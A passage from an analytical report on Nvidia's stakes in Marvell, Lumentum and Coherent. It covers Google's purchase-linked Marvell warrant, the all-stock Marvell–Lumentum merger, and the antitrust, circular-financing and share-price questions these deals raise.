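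Most of that right depends on how much Google buys from Marvell. Google's right to 1,360,867 of the shares (2.3%) vests, or becomes available to it, in quarterly instalments over the first year, however much it buys. The other 57.6 million shares vest in 240 equal steps of about 240,000, one for each $500 million that Marvell earns from Google's custom chips, so Google would have to spend $120 billion to receive them all.

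Purchases count from August 2026 to the end of Marvell's fiscal 2033, about six and a half years, so Google would have to spend an average of $18.5 billion a year, or $4.6 billion a quarter. Marvell's total revenue was $3.155 billion in the quarter to October 2026.

Google's spending in the later years would have to be much higher than the average. In May, before the Google agreement, Marvell expected custom-chip revenue of a little over $4 billion in the year to January 2028 and more than $10 billion in the year after. Even if all of that revenue came from Google, it would have spent only about $15 billion by January 2029 and would then need to spend more than $26 billion a year for four years.

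Google may therefore receive far fewer than the maximum 59 million shares. If it bought $20 billion of custom chips, still a very large order for Marvell, it would earn about 11 million shares, half the number Nvidia can get by converting its Marvell preferred stock.

### How strong the incentive is

The warrant works like a rebate whose size depends on Marvell's share price. If the shares traded at $306.58, $100 above the warrant's exercise price of $206.58, each $500 million of purchases would earn Google a profit of about $24 million, or 4.8% of what it spent. If the shares traded at double the exercise price, the rebate would be about 10%. If they stayed below the exercise price until the warrant expired, Google would get no rebate.

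A rebate of 5% or 10% matters on orders of this size, but it would not make up for a late or slow chip. The rebate is more likely to influence Google when two suppliers offer similar designs, or when Google decides how to divide work between them. Google's orders could also help raise Marvell's share price, which would increase the rebate on Google's next orders.

Google has not promised to buy anything under the warrant, and Marvell describes the qualifying purchases as discretionary. Purchases made on Google's behalf also qualify, so orders from a manufacturer that builds Google's servers could count.

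| | Google's warrant | Nvidia's preferred stock |
|---|---|---|
| Cash to Marvell at the start | None under the warrant | $2 billion |
| Marvell common shares | Up to 58,970,907 | 21,778,000 |
| Price per share | $206.58 | About $91.84 |
| Purchases needed | $120 billion for the full number | None |
| If Marvell's share price falls | Google can let the warrant expire | Nvidia's stake loses value |

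Nvidia gave Marvell money it could spend immediately and took the risk that the shares would fall. Google took no such risk, but it gets almost nothing unless it becomes a much larger customer. Google's warrant is more useful for Marvell's revenue because it rewards Google for placing orders, while Nvidia's stake gains from a rise in Marvell's share price whether or not Nvidia buys more Marvell chips.

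Google's orders could also make Nvidia's stake more valuable, but not by enough to offset any GPU sales Nvidia loses to the new chips.

### The terms of the merger

Marvell will pay for Lumentum entirely in its own stock. Lumentum's shareholders will receive 4.5 Marvell shares for each of theirs and will own about 33% of the combined company, and Marvell's current shareholders will own the rest, according to the joint statement published by Marvell (2026). Both boards approved the deal unanimously.

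Matt Murphy will remain Marvell's chairman and chief executive. Three Lumentum directors, including its chief executive, Michael Hurlston, will join Marvell's board of seven. The companies expect to cut costs by more than $1 billion a year, equal to a third of Lumentum's revenue in the year to June 2026.

Murphy wants to design the electrical and optical parts of a connection together. Marvell makes signal processors, amplifiers and switches, while Lumentum makes lasers, transceivers and optical circuit switches. The companies expect demand to move from separate modules towards optics built into the rack and eventually into the chip package, where the parts have to fit together much more closely. Marvell, which has always relied on other companies to make its chips, would also get its own laser factories.

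The companies valued Lumentum at $115 billion including debt, or about 38 times its revenue in the year to June. That is about $1,132 a share, 63% more than Nvidia had paid eight months earlier. The price was 23.9% above Lumentum's close on 28 October, the last trading day before reports of the talks affected the shares.

These figures were out of date by the time the companies announced them. They are based on Marvell's 28 October share price of about $252. Dina (2026), in *Marvell to buy Nvidia-backed Lumentum in a $115bn all-stock deal*, cites a Bloomberg figure of $172.2 billion for Marvell's market value two days later. With about 900 million shares, that is around $190 a share.

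At $190, 4.5 Marvell shares were worth about $860, which put the deal's total value nearer $90 billion than $115 billion. Lumentum's shares had closed at roughly $914 on 28 October, so the premium had disappeared before the deal was official. Because the exchange ratio is fixed, Lumentum's shareholders will benefit if Marvell's price recovers but will not get extra shares to make up for a fall.

The lower price also made Google's warrant less valuable. At $252 a share, Google could have made $45 on every share it had earned. At $190, buying Marvell shares on the stock exchange would have been cheaper than using the warrant, although the warrant still has almost seven years to run.

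### What Nvidia's shares would become

Nvidia's 2,876,415 Lumentum shares would convert into about 12.9 million Marvell shares at the agreed ratio. Adding the 21.8 million from its Marvell preferred stock gives 34.7 million. This assumes that Nvidia keeps both stakes and that each Lumentum preferred share still counts as one common share, though an unpublished clause in Nvidia's purchase agreement allows for some adjustment.

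If Marvell's roughly 900 million existing shares make up 67% of the combined company, it would have around 1.34 billion shares in total, and Nvidia would own about 2.6%. Nvidia's stake would be slightly smaller if more employee shares and convertible debt turned into stock.

Nvidia would have paid $4 billion for these shares, an average of about $115 each. It paid the equivalent of about $155 per Marvell share for the Lumentum portion and $92 for the shares it bought directly from Marvell. At Marvell's share price of $190 just before the announcement, the shares would have been worth about $6.6 billion.

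Google could end up with more Marvell shares than Nvidia has. To pass Nvidia's 34.7 million shares, Google would have to spend about $70 billion on custom chips and then exercise the warrant. If it earned and bought all 59 million shares the warrant covers, it would own about 4% of the combined company.

### How the merger affects the preferred stock

The certificate for Lumentum's preferred stock has a category for takeovers called a "Deemed Liquidation Event". A merger counts as one unless Lumentum's existing shareholders end up with at least half of the voting power in the new owner. They would have about a third of Marvell, so this merger counts.

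In many startups, such a clause lets preferred shareholders take their money back before anyone else is paid. Under the terms Lumentum filed in March, Nvidia is paid only as a common shareholder would be, so it would receive 4.5 Marvell shares for each preferred share, even if those 4.5 shares were worth less than the $695.31 it paid.

The calculation also ignores any limits on conversion, so Nvidia would receive its full payment even if it had not yet obtained antitrust clearance to convert. Under a separate clause, if a merger exchanged only the common stock, Nvidia would keep its preferred shares and could convert each one into what a common shareholder had received, which would again be 4.5 Marvell shares.

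Nvidia would get the same number of shares by either route, but not necessarily the same voting rights. If it received Marvell common stock, it could vote those 12.9 million shares, about 1% of the total, in elections for Marvell's directors. Because the shares would be worth billions of dollars, Nvidia might need separate antitrust clearance before receiving them. Marvell could avoid this by giving Nvidia more preferred stock that carries no vote for directors.

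### Whether Nvidia can vote on the deal

Nvidia can probably vote at both companies, because its preferred stock carries a vote on everything except the election of directors. Marvell's *8-K* (2026) on its June shareholder meeting confirms that holders of preferred shares could vote there as if they had converted them to common stock.

Both companies' shareholders must approve the deal. Lumentum's have to vote because Marvell is buying their company, and Marvell's have to vote because Nasdaq, the exchange where it is listed, requires approval for such a large issue of new shares. Marvell would issue more than 400 million, equal to almost half of its existing stock.

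Nvidia has about 3% of the votes at Lumentum and 2.4% at Marvell, enough to matter only if a vote is close. Its position is slightly stronger at Lumentum. Delaware law normally requires a majority of all the target's voting shares to approve a merger, so abstaining in the Lumentum vote has the same effect as voting against the deal.

Nvidia's right to block harmful changes to its Lumentum preferred stock does not seem to let it veto the merger, because the clause does not mention mergers. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), a Delaware court ruled that similar wording gave preferred shareholders no separate vote on a merger. Nvidia would also struggle to show that it had been treated badly, since it would receive the same payment as everyone else.

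According to the joint statement, closing depends on the two shareholder votes, regulatory approvals and "other customary closing conditions". The statement does not list Nvidia's consent as a condition or announce an agreement on how Nvidia will vote. Nvidia's share purchase agreements could restrict its vote, but neither Lumentum nor Marvell attached them to its March filing.

As a shareholder, Nvidia has little reason to care whether Marvell is paying too much. If the terms shifted $10 billion of value from Marvell's shareholders to Lumentum's, Nvidia would lose about $240 million on its Marvell stake and gain about $300 million on its Lumentum stake. Its vote is more likely to depend on how the merger affects its supply of lasers.

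### Why the merger is awkward for Nvidia

When Nvidia signed its agreement with Lumentum, Lumentum was an independent supplier with no AI chips of its own. Marvell has a custom-chip business to promote, and it has network switches that compete with Nvidia's, including one with co-packaged optics.

The most immediate problem is who gets lasers during a shortage. After the merger, Marvell would decide how to divide Lumentum's output among customers while also needing lasers for its own products. For example, it might have to choose between sending high-power lasers to Nvidia for Spectrum-X switches and using them in a Marvell switch for a cloud company.

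The choice is harder because Google has long used optical circuit switches, one of Lumentum's products, to connect its TPUs. Marvell could therefore become Google's supplier of both custom chips and the optical equipment that links them. The warrant rewards Google only for custom chips, but Marvell would have good reason to look after Google's optical orders too.

Nvidia's orders would also reveal some of its plans. A laser supplier has to know how many lasers a customer needs, how powerful they must be and when to deliver them. Marvell could use this information to estimate how many switches Nvidia intended to build and when a new generation would arrive. The companies could agree to keep such information within the laser business, but Nvidia would have to trust Marvell to do so.

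The merger would create a similar problem for Nvidia's joint research. On 2 March Nvidia agreed to develop optical technology with Lumentum, and on 31 March it agreed to work with Marvell on silicon photonics (Marvell, 2026). Nvidia presumably expected to decide separately what to share with each. After the merger, one company would be its partner on both projects and could use what it learned in products for Nvidia's rivals, unless the contracts prevented it.

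Even so, Marvell would have little to gain from cutting Nvidia off. Laser factories are expensive, and Nvidia has promised Lumentum billions of dollars of orders. Marvell also depends on Nvidia for permission to put NVLink in its customers' chips. Nvidia is more likely to face smaller disadvantages, such as slower access to the newest lasers, worse prices or lower priority for extra supply.

The timing is unfortunate for Nvidia too. Marvell and Lumentum expect to complete the merger at about the time Lumentum's Greensboro plant opens, so Marvell may own the plant almost as soon as it starts making lasers.

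### Contracts and Coherent

Nvidia's best protection is the supply agreement it already has. A change of owner does not normally cancel a company's contracts, so if Lumentum becomes a subsidiary of Marvell, it will still owe Nvidia whatever it promised in March, unless the agreement has a clause covering takeovers.

The protection may not last long after the merger. The agreement has no published end date, but if it ran for five years from March 2026, for example, less than three years would remain after a closing in mid-2028. When it expired, Nvidia would have to negotiate a new contract with Marvell.

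A takeover clause could help either side. It might let Nvidia reduce its purchase commitment if a competitor bought Lumentum, or require Lumentum to guarantee a minimum supply. The joint statement announces no change to the supply agreement, so Nvidia's existing rights should continue at least until closing.

Nvidia's other obvious response is to buy more from Coherent. Coherent does not design AI accelerators, so Nvidia has less reason to worry about sharing its plans with the company.

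Coherent could not easily replace Lumentum, because it has been short of lasers and has promised much of its output to other customers. Its next expansion should be complete by the end of 2027, just before the merger could close, but Nvidia would need to reserve part of the extra output well in advance and test the new lasers in its own equipment.

Relying more on Coherent would also weaken the benefit of having two suppliers. If Nvidia came to see Lumentum as less dependable, Coherent could charge more. Nvidia might then look to other laser makers, such as Mitsubishi Electric and Sumitomo Electric in Japan, but they would need time to expand too.

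Nvidia will therefore probably keep buying from both companies and give Coherent a larger share of new orders. The merger does not create an immediate shortage, since nothing changes before 2028, but it gives Nvidia a reason to sign longer contracts with both Lumentum and its competitors in the next year or so.

### Antitrust reviews and the state of the deal

The companies allowed themselves 14 to 20 months to complete the merger, which suggests they expect long antitrust reviews. Marvell mostly makes electronics and Lumentum mostly makes light sources, so they compete directly in few products. Regulators are more likely to ask whether Marvell could withhold lasers from its rivals, or offer better terms to customers who also buy its chips.

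That gives Nvidia more influence than its 3% of Lumentum's votes does. Regulators usually ask large customers how a merger would affect them, and Nvidia could give evidence about the shortage and how hard it is to change suppliers. It could oppose the merger or ask for guaranteed access to lasers as a condition of approval. Broadcom and transceiver makers might have similar concerns.

When Nvidia bought Mellanox in 2020, China's competition authority required it to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. A similar condition could protect buyers of Lumentum's lasers, but it would not help Nvidia if it covered only Chinese customers.

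China could also delay or block the merger. Intel abandoned its purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower in 2023 after failing to obtain Chinese approval in time. The United States and the European Union are likely to examine the merger because many AI companies depend on optical parts.

If the deal fails, Marvell would owe Lumentum a termination fee of up to $5.8 billion in some circumstances and $3.2 billion in others, while Lumentum could owe Marvell $2.9 billion, according to Eastmoney's *迈威尔与Lumentum约定巨额交易终止费 特定情形下双方最高分别支付58亿美元和29亿美元* (2026). The highest fee equals about 70% of Marvell's revenue in the year to January 2026.

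Eastmoney reports the amounts but not what would trigger each payment. In most large mergers, the seller pays if it leaves for a better offer, and the buyer pays if regulators block the deal. Marvell would therefore probably owe the $5.8 billion if the deal failed to win antitrust approval. If so, Marvell has a strong reason to offer Nvidia and other customers supply guarantees rather than fight a regulator over them.

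The merger was still pending in early December 2026. Until it closes, Lumentum remains a separate company, and Nvidia has a claim on its lasers that does not depend on Marvell.

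## How analysts read the pattern

Nvidia's executives say the company invests in suppliers because they need money to expand as fast as Nvidia wants. Some analysts and journalists think Nvidia is drawing rivals into its own technology or paying for its own sales. Others see a profitable investment, or a way to hold back competitors. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and one that fits the laser makers may not fit Marvell.

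### Securing scarce parts

Nvidia said its investments in Lumentum and Coherent would enable both companies to expand manufacturing and research. On the November results call, Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said suppliers were "working feverishly to build more" and might need "assistance in terms of capital", according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). She called helping them a very good use of Nvidia's money.

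Burke, the Futurum analyst, reads the laser deals the same way. A data centre contains many parts that cost little compared with the GPUs, but a shortage of any one can delay the whole sale. Nvidia's $4 billion investment in Lumentum and Coherent equals about 3.5% of its revenue in the quarter to October 2026. If extra lasers prevented even a modest delay in its sales, the deals would be easy to justify, especially as Nvidia still owns the shares.

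This explains why Nvidia would want more lasers, but not why it would buy shares, since a purchase commitment also encourages a supplier to build. However, a commitment usually brings in cash only when the lasers ship, perhaps two years after the supplier starts paying for the factory. Money from new shares arrives at once and, unlike a loan, never has to be repaid.

Nvidia's 4% stake gives Lumentum little reassurance that Nvidia won't demand lower prices once the factory is built. For every $100 of profit that Nvidia took from Lumentum through lower prices, it would lose about $4 on its shares. A contract that fixed prices would protect Lumentum far better.

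The November 2026 supply agreements are the best evidence that Nvidia did not strictly need to buy stakes in its suppliers. In one of them, Kinsus agreed to expand, and Nvidia announced no purchase of Kinsus shares.

Burke would probably reply that the laser makers were taking a bigger risk. Kinsus makes a part that Nvidia already buys in large quantities. Lumentum and Coherent were expanding partly for co-packaged optics, which had earned them almost nothing by March 2026, so a bank would be more cautious about lending for their expansion.

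Their spending so far only partly supports this. Lumentum bought its Greensboro plant within weeks of the deal, but it also spent cash on managing its debt. A better test would compare the two companies with laser makers outside the March deals, such as Mitsubishi Electric and Sumitomo Electric. If those companies expanded just as quickly, Nvidia's equity probably made little difference to the supply of lasers.

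The new capacity may also arrive late. Futurum's main forecast has shortages of memory and advanced packaging easing in 2028 or 2029, and Burke thought the optics shortage could take about as long to ease. The Greensboro plant should open in 2028. If the shortage ends soon afterwards, Nvidia will pay less for lasers but lose money on its shares in the companies that make them.

None of this explains the Marvell stake very well, because Marvell had no factory to build, could have paid its own suppliers without Nvidia's cash, and received no announced purchase commitment.

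### Drawing partners and rivals into Nvidia's technology

Tom's Hardware offers an explanation that fits Marvell better. It calls NVLink Fusion a "soft ecosystem lock-in" and compares it to a tax on custom chips. Large cloud companies will design their own accelerators whatever Nvidia does, so Nvidia gains if Marvell helps some of them connect those chips through NVLink. Those companies then buy other Nvidia parts and get used to building around its racks.

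Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave a similar explanation in the joint announcement published by Marvell. He said the two companies were enabling customers to use Nvidia's "AI infrastructure ecosystem" to build specialised computing. Huang presented this as a convenience, while Tom's Hardware presents it as a trap. A customer might worry because, according to IEEE ComSoc, a data centre built only on NVLink gives Nvidia "massive bargaining power" over the next purchase.

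NAND Research makes a similar argument about optics. It expects that customers will find individual parts harder to replace once Nvidia has designed its switches and lasers to work together. It describes the laser deals as a way to get the benefits of owning a supplier without buying one. Kerravala has long argued that Nvidia's real protection comes from the systems, software and supply chain around its chips. If so, Nvidia loses a GPU sale when it lets another company's accelerator into its rack, but protects the rest of its business.

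The contracts leave the partners a lot of freedom, though. Lumentum and Coherent can sell to anyone, and Nvidia has few votes at any of the three companies. Marvell still designs switches for UALink and Ethernet, and it is developing chips for use with Google's TPUs. Tom's Hardware wrote that Nvidia would earn revenue on every rack deployed, but that applies only to racks that use NVLink Fusion, and Marvell's customers can choose another interconnect.

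Nvidia's control over Marvell comes mainly from the NVLink licence. Marvell joined the NVLink programme ten months before the investment, and most other members joined without receiving billions of dollars. The investment may have led Marvell to put more effort into NVLink, but it did not create Marvell's dependence on Nvidia.

Supporters of the lock-in argument can answer that influence doesn't require exclusivity. Marvell has a limited number of engineers, and those working on NVLink products aren't working on UALink ones. IEEE ComSoc also thinks customers who want both companies' products may choose NVLink because Nvidia and Marvell have promised that their products will work together. This is plausible, but no customer has publicly cited the partnership as its reason for choosing NVLink.

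A cloud company moving a Marvell design from UALink to NVLink, or Marvell dropping its UALink switches, would be much stronger evidence. Tom's Hardware raises the possibility that Broadcom's customers might eventually feel pressure to fit their chips into NVLink racks. If Broadcom joined the programme without receiving an investment, NVLink's popularity would be a better explanation than Nvidia's shareholdings.

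### Circular financing

The most common criticism of Nvidia's investments is that they pay for its own sales. *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI's Circular Economy* (Uberti, Mollica and Galkina, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, counted at least 293 Nvidia deals since 2023. It found that Nvidia's holdings in listed companies, worth more than $48 billion at the end of September, were concentrated among buyers of its products. *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026) reported that many of the private companies in the portfolio also buy Nvidia's products.

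Critics worry about what happens when Nvidia invests in a young AI company that spends some of the money on Nvidia chips. Nvidia reports higher sales, investors become more optimistic about AI, and the young company can more easily raise money and order more chips. If it never earns enough from its own customers, the orders stop and Nvidia's shares in it lose value. Something similar happened around 2001 to Lucent, a telephone equipment maker that had lent money to its customers. Many of them failed, leaving Lucent with bad debts and fewer buyers.

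The Financial Times columnist Rana Foroohar shares this concern and likens Nvidia's customer financing to a Jenga tower in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* (2026). Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against companies, joked that Nvidia's financial partners might next appear together at a congressional hearing in 2031 to explain AI financing. He was responding to Nvidia's plan to raise $500 billion for data centres, according to 华尔街见闻's *回应“5000亿美元融资质疑”！黄仁勋：英伟达“AI工厂”正成为“投资级资产*.

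Central banks have raised the issue in more cautious terms. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that circular financing makes it hard to judge how much real demand there is. The US Federal Reserve looked at GPU makers' guarantees to lenders that the chips will keep a certain value. These guarantees often come with share purchases and create a "circular financing" dynamic, according to Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), which describes the Fed's report.

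#### Where the money goes

The table compares two hypothetical $2 billion investments by Nvidia, one in a customer and one in a supplier. The customer, a cloud company, spends 60% of the money on Nvidia systems. The supplier, a laser maker, spends all of it on expansion, and Nvidia later buys $1 billion of lasers from it.

| | Cloud company | Laser maker |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia pays for new shares | $2 billion | $2 billion |
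| The company buys Nvidia systems | $1.2 billion | None |
| The company spends on other things | $0.8 billion | $2 billion |
| Nvidia later buys the company's products | None | $1 billion |
| Nvidia's revenue from the company | $1.2 billion | None |
| Nvidia's net payment, before its production costs | $0.8 billion | $3 billion |

Nvidia invests $1.2 billion in the cloud company and gets it back as revenue when the company buys Nvidia's systems. At a gross margin of about 75%, Nvidia spends $300 million making the systems and reports $900 million of gross profit. It also still owns its shares in the cloud company.

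The cloud company can increase the effect by borrowing. If the new $2 billion helps it borrow another $6 billion, and it spends 60% of the total on Nvidia systems, Nvidia receives $4.8 billion in orders, more than twice what it invested. Even if the company spends Nvidia's $2 billion only on land and electricity, it has more of its other money left for GPUs.

Besides buying CoreWeave shares, Nvidia committed to spending more than $6 billion on CoreWeave's services through 2032, according to Tom's Hardware. CoreWeave can use that income to help buy more Nvidia systems.

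The laser maker has no use for large numbers of GPUs. It spends Nvidia's investment on construction, equipment and wages, and Nvidia pays it again when it delivers the lasers, so both payments go from Nvidia to the laser maker. Nvidia resells the lasers inside its switches, but the laser maker does not fund the buyers of those switches.

The same is true of Marvell, which mainly pays chip manufacturers, engineers and other suppliers. Marvell and the laser makers may buy some Nvidia computers for design work. But even if they spent the entire $6 billion on Nvidia products, that would be only about 5% of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter. Circular financing is therefore a poor explanation for these three stakes, though it is a reasonable concern about others in the portfolio.

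#### How much of Nvidia's demand could be circular

Osmonbekov reported that Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier. If those companies had immediately spent all of that money on Nvidia's products, the orders would have made up about a fifth of Nvidia's $293.6 billion revenue over the same nine months.

The real share from equity alone was probably much lower, because companies also spent the money on other things and some of it went to suppliers. The calculation still shows that most of Nvidia's revenue did not come directly from its own investments. But it leaves out the extra borrowing that Nvidia's investments and guarantees make possible, so it doesn't show how much the revenue depends on that borrowing.

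In an August television interview, Huang said critics had missed the point. According to 卞 (2026), in *黄仁勋再斥“循环融资”质疑*, AI developers are the first startups to need tens of billions of dollars, and they lack the credit ratings and financial history to borrow cheaply. Huang argued that Nvidia can fill this gap at low risk because if one customer got into trouble, another could use the same computing equipment.

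That is a good answer if a single company fails, but a much weaker one if the whole industry cuts back, because the other customers would also want less equipment. Huang's point about the cost of AI explains why these companies need financing, but it doesn't show that they will earn enough to pay for the chips. The best evidence would be growing revenue from their own users and heavy use of the computing capacity they have already bought.

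#### The worries that remain for suppliers

Investing in suppliers adds to Nvidia's dependence on AI spending. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed" because in a downturn it would sell fewer chips and its stakes in other companies would lose value. Lumentum, Coherent and Marvell all depend on the same data centres, so their shares would probably fall at about the same time as Nvidia's sales.

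For Nvidia, these three stakes add little risk. If they became worthless, it would lose the $6 billion it paid, less than 8% of its operating income in the October quarter. Its credit guarantees, which Kress put at $118 billion, are a far larger risk. The suppliers are more exposed because they could be left with expensive new factories just as orders fell and selling shares became harder. Nvidia's stakes do not oblige it to give them more money.

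Worries about AI spending extend well beyond Nvidia. *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 87% of 23 market contacts surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York named AI among the main possible shocks to the financial system, up from half of 20 contacts in the spring. The contacts mentioned uncertain returns on AI spending and a possible fall in AI shares. The survey did not cover investments in laser makers.

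A supplier may also become less independent if its biggest customer is a shareholder. The chief executives of Marvell and Lumentum called Huang before announcing their merger, and he responded positively, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Newtalk's *輝達兩家公司都有投資* (2026). Companies often consult an important customer before a merger, so the call does not prove that Nvidia's shares gave it influence over the deal. But it does suggest that Nvidia has much more informal influence than its 2% to 4% of the votes would imply.

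Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, called Nvidia's reaction "very positive" and said the merged company could supply Nvidia faster, though he had an interest in making the deal sound welcome. Michael Kanellos, an analyst at Counterpoint, called the deal a bitter result for Nvidia and expected it to look for other suppliers, mainly Coherent (권, 2026, *마벨, '엔비디아 픽' 루멘텀 154조원에 인수…AI 레이저 공급망 재편*). If Kanellos is right, Marvell and Lumentum were independent enough to make a deal that Nvidia would not have chosen.

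### Profitable investments

Huang also defended Nvidia's investments by predicting large returns at low risk. He was talking about AI developers and data centres, but the argument could apply even better to suppliers. Nvidia knows more than most investors about future demand for lasers because it places many of the orders. It can also agree to buy a supplier's shares at roughly the current price, then announce a supply agreement that makes them more valuable.

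Nvidia's approval can raise a company's share price by itself. Marvell's shares jumped more than 20% in after-hours trading in June after Huang called it the next trillion-dollar company, according to Feedbagel's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang predicts Marvell Technology could become next trillion-dollar company*. Huang announced no large new order with the remark, but the jump raised the paper value of the Marvell shares Nvidia already owned.

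Nvidia bought new shares directly from companies that knew about the planned agreements, whereas in ordinary insider trading, someone trades on secret information with a person who doesn't have it. The companies' other shareholders gave up a small part of the business but also gained from the announcement.

Most of the gain from Nvidia's announcements went to other shareholders. If a laser maker worth $50 billion rose by 10% on the news, its shareholders would gain $5 billion, of which Nvidia, with 4% of the shares, would get $200 million. An investor interested mainly in profit could have bargained for a discount, like the one Nvidia got at Intel, or for a warrant like Google's, which would have limited its losses. Nvidia instead accepted shares with almost no special financial protection.

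The gains are also small for Nvidia. Based on the merger terms and Marvell's share price in late October, Nvidia's stakes in Lumentum and Marvell had gained about $2.6 billion, or about 3% of its operating income for the quarter.

Paper gains can also shrink quickly. Osmonbekov reported that Nvidia's net gains on all its shareholdings fell from $15.9 billion in the April quarter to $1.8 billion in the October quarter, and that the October figure included a $1 billion loss on private holdings. The gap between Nvidia's reported and adjusted earnings that quarter was smaller than $1.8 billion, so other adjustments must have offset part of the gain.

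Judging Nvidia's skill as an investor would require comparing its returns with those of similar companies it did not invest in. Optical shares had already risen sharply before March 2026, and an investor who bought all of them might have done as well. Kisner thought Nvidia had another incentive to keep investing, because investors bid up its shares for supporting the AI boom.

Profit was therefore probably a bonus in the supplier deals rather than their main purpose, but it still makes them easier to defend than a subsidy. If the shares keep their value, Nvidia will have helped pay for new laser factories at little or no final cost.

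### Effects on competition

NAND Research wrote in March that Nvidia's competitors faced a widening gap in optics. AMD had joined Nvidia in a $500 million funding round for Ayar Labs, a startup that makes optical connections for chips, but neither AMD nor Intel had announced a comparable supply deal. NAND Research warned that they risked falling further behind unless they secured their own supplies.

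It presented this as a commercial advantage for Nvidia. A competition authority could see the same facts as a threat to competition. If lasers are scarce and Nvidia has reserved a large part of the output, a rival might have to wait longer or pay more. Customers who cannot get enough of the rival's systems would then buy from Nvidia. The Marvell deal raises a separate concern because it could encourage Marvell, an important backer of UALink, to put more effort into NVLink.

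The laser deals could also help competitors. Lumentum and Coherent are building capacity that they can sell to anyone, and Broadcom has its own laser factories, as 권 noted. Whether rivals lose out depends on how much of the new supply Nvidia has reserved. If Nvidia paid for ten new production lines and reserved six, other buyers would have four more than before. If it reserved all ten and part of the existing output, other buyers would have less supply than before.

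The contracts matter more than the shares. A 4% stake without a board seat does not normally give Nvidia the right to see a competitor's orders or stop a supplier from filling them. Nvidia's rights to suppliers' capacity could affect who gets lasers, and its control of NVLink licences affects which chips can connect to its racks. Nvidia could hold those capacity rights and control the licences without owning any shares.

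US antitrust law can apply to the purchase of a minority stake. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over its 23% stake in General Motors, which had helped it win the carmaker's orders for paint and fabric. Nvidia's stakes are much smaller and come with nonexclusive contracts, so a similar case would be much harder to make. There would be clear evidence of harm if a supplier turned away Nvidia's competitors because of its ties to Nvidia, or if Marvell had secretly agreed to limit its work on UALink.

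NAND Research expected regulators to object if Nvidia bought a laser maker outright, but it cited no official statement or inquiry about the stakes. Tom's Hardware mentioned none in its analysis of the Marvell deal either. Regulators can look into a deal without announcing it, but there is no public case here. In the closest example, the Federal Trade Commission ended the waiting period early and allowed Nvidia to proceed with a larger investment in Intel, a direct competitor.

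In September 2025, China's competition authority announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's antitrust law in connection with its purchase of Mellanox. The investigation concerns conditions China set when it approved the full takeover in 2020. It shows that Chinese officials can reopen a deal years after approving it, but is not evidence that they object to Nvidia's minority stakes.

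Marvell's planned purchase of Lumentum could expose Nvidia to the same problem. Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint, said Marvell was buying secure access to something its competitors have to rely on. According to 권, regulators may take longer to review the deal because the laser shortage could give Marvell more power over prices. Kanellos expected Nvidia not to oppose the merger publicly. But if Nvidia privately asked regulators to guarantee its laser supply, its rivals could ask them to examine how much of that supply Nvidia had already reserved.

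## The effect on Marvell's and Nvidia's shares

Marvell's shares rose 12.8% to close at $99.05 on 31 March 2026, the day the companies announced Nvidia's investment. Nvidia's shares rose 5.6% to $174.40 and the S&P 500 rose 2.9%, according to SentiSense's *Nvidia Invests $2B in Marvell for AI Infrastructure Expansion*. AllMind AI's *Stock Market Today, March 31* gives the same closing price for Marvell and a trading volume of 50.9 million shares, almost three times the usual level. *NVIDIA Invested $2 Billion in Marvell* (South, 2026) gives Marvell's rise as 12.42%.

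These figures imply that Marvell had closed at about $87.80 the day before. Nvidia's conversion price of $91.84 was therefore almost 5% above the market price, whereas Nvidia had bought its Intel shares at a discount. Within hours, Nvidia had a paper profit, as its stake was worth $2.16 billion at $99.05 a share.

Shares in Lumentum and Coherent had also risen sharply on 2 March. Those companies announced orders from Nvidia along with the investments, which gave investors a reason to expect higher sales. Marvell announced no orders, but SentiSense reported that the investment firm Wedbush thought investors had realised NVLink Fusion could become the main standard for linking chips inside a rack.

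### How much of the rise came from the deal

The whole market rose strongly on 31 March, so Marvell's shares would probably have gone up without Nvidia. To estimate a deal's effect, analysts work out how much the shares would normally have risen on such a day and subtract that from the actual rise:

effect of the deal = actual rise − (beta × rise in the market)

Beta measures how strongly a share tends to move with the market. A share with a beta of 2 usually rises 2% when the market rises 1%. Analysts normally calculate beta from several months of earlier prices. Chip companies often have betas above 1, so the table includes three values for Marvell. Marvell is assumed to have about 877 million shares, which were worth $77 billion in total before the deal.

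| Assumed beta | Expected rise | Rise left over | Value of the rise left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 9.9% | $7.6 billion |
| 1.5 | 4.4% | 8.4% | $6.5 billion |
| 2 | 5.8% | 7.0% | $5.4 billion |

On these assumptions, the deal added 7% to 10% to Marvell's share price. Nvidia's rise provides a rough check, because much of the same news affects both companies. Subtracting Nvidia's 5.6% from Marvell's 12.8% leaves 7.2%, near the bottom of the range.

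### Why the $2 billion does not explain the gain

Marvell's market value rose by $9.9 billion on the day, about five times what Nvidia paid. After subtracting the effect of the broader market, the increase was roughly three to four times the investment.

Nvidia's cash accounts for almost none of the rise of more than $11 in Marvell's share price, because Marvell gave up shares in return. At the previous day's price, 21.8 million common shares would have cost $1.91 billion. Marvell received $2 billion for them, so its existing shareholders gained less than $90 million, or about 10 cents a share.

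Investors must have expected the partnership to bring Marvell more business or make its existing business safer. If they were counting only on extra sales, Marvell would need $13.5 billion of them to earn $5.4 billion, even before tax, at a 40% operating margin, the top of its target range. That is more than one and a half times its revenue in the year to January 2026. One or two big cloud customers could buy that much over several years, but none had announced an order.

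The estimate is also imprecise. If Marvell's shares typically move about 3% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, those reasons would add or subtract up to 6 percentage points on most days. The deal's real effect could then be anywhere from about 1% to 16%, or from under $1 billion to about $12 billion. The 3% is only an illustration, but Marvell's shares are volatile. They rose 9.5% in one session in October and fell 7% on one day in November.

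The calculation also cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the partnership, because investors learned of both at once. It measures what investors expected on 31 March, and they could easily have been wrong about a programme that takes years to produce revenue.

### Marvell's shares from March to December

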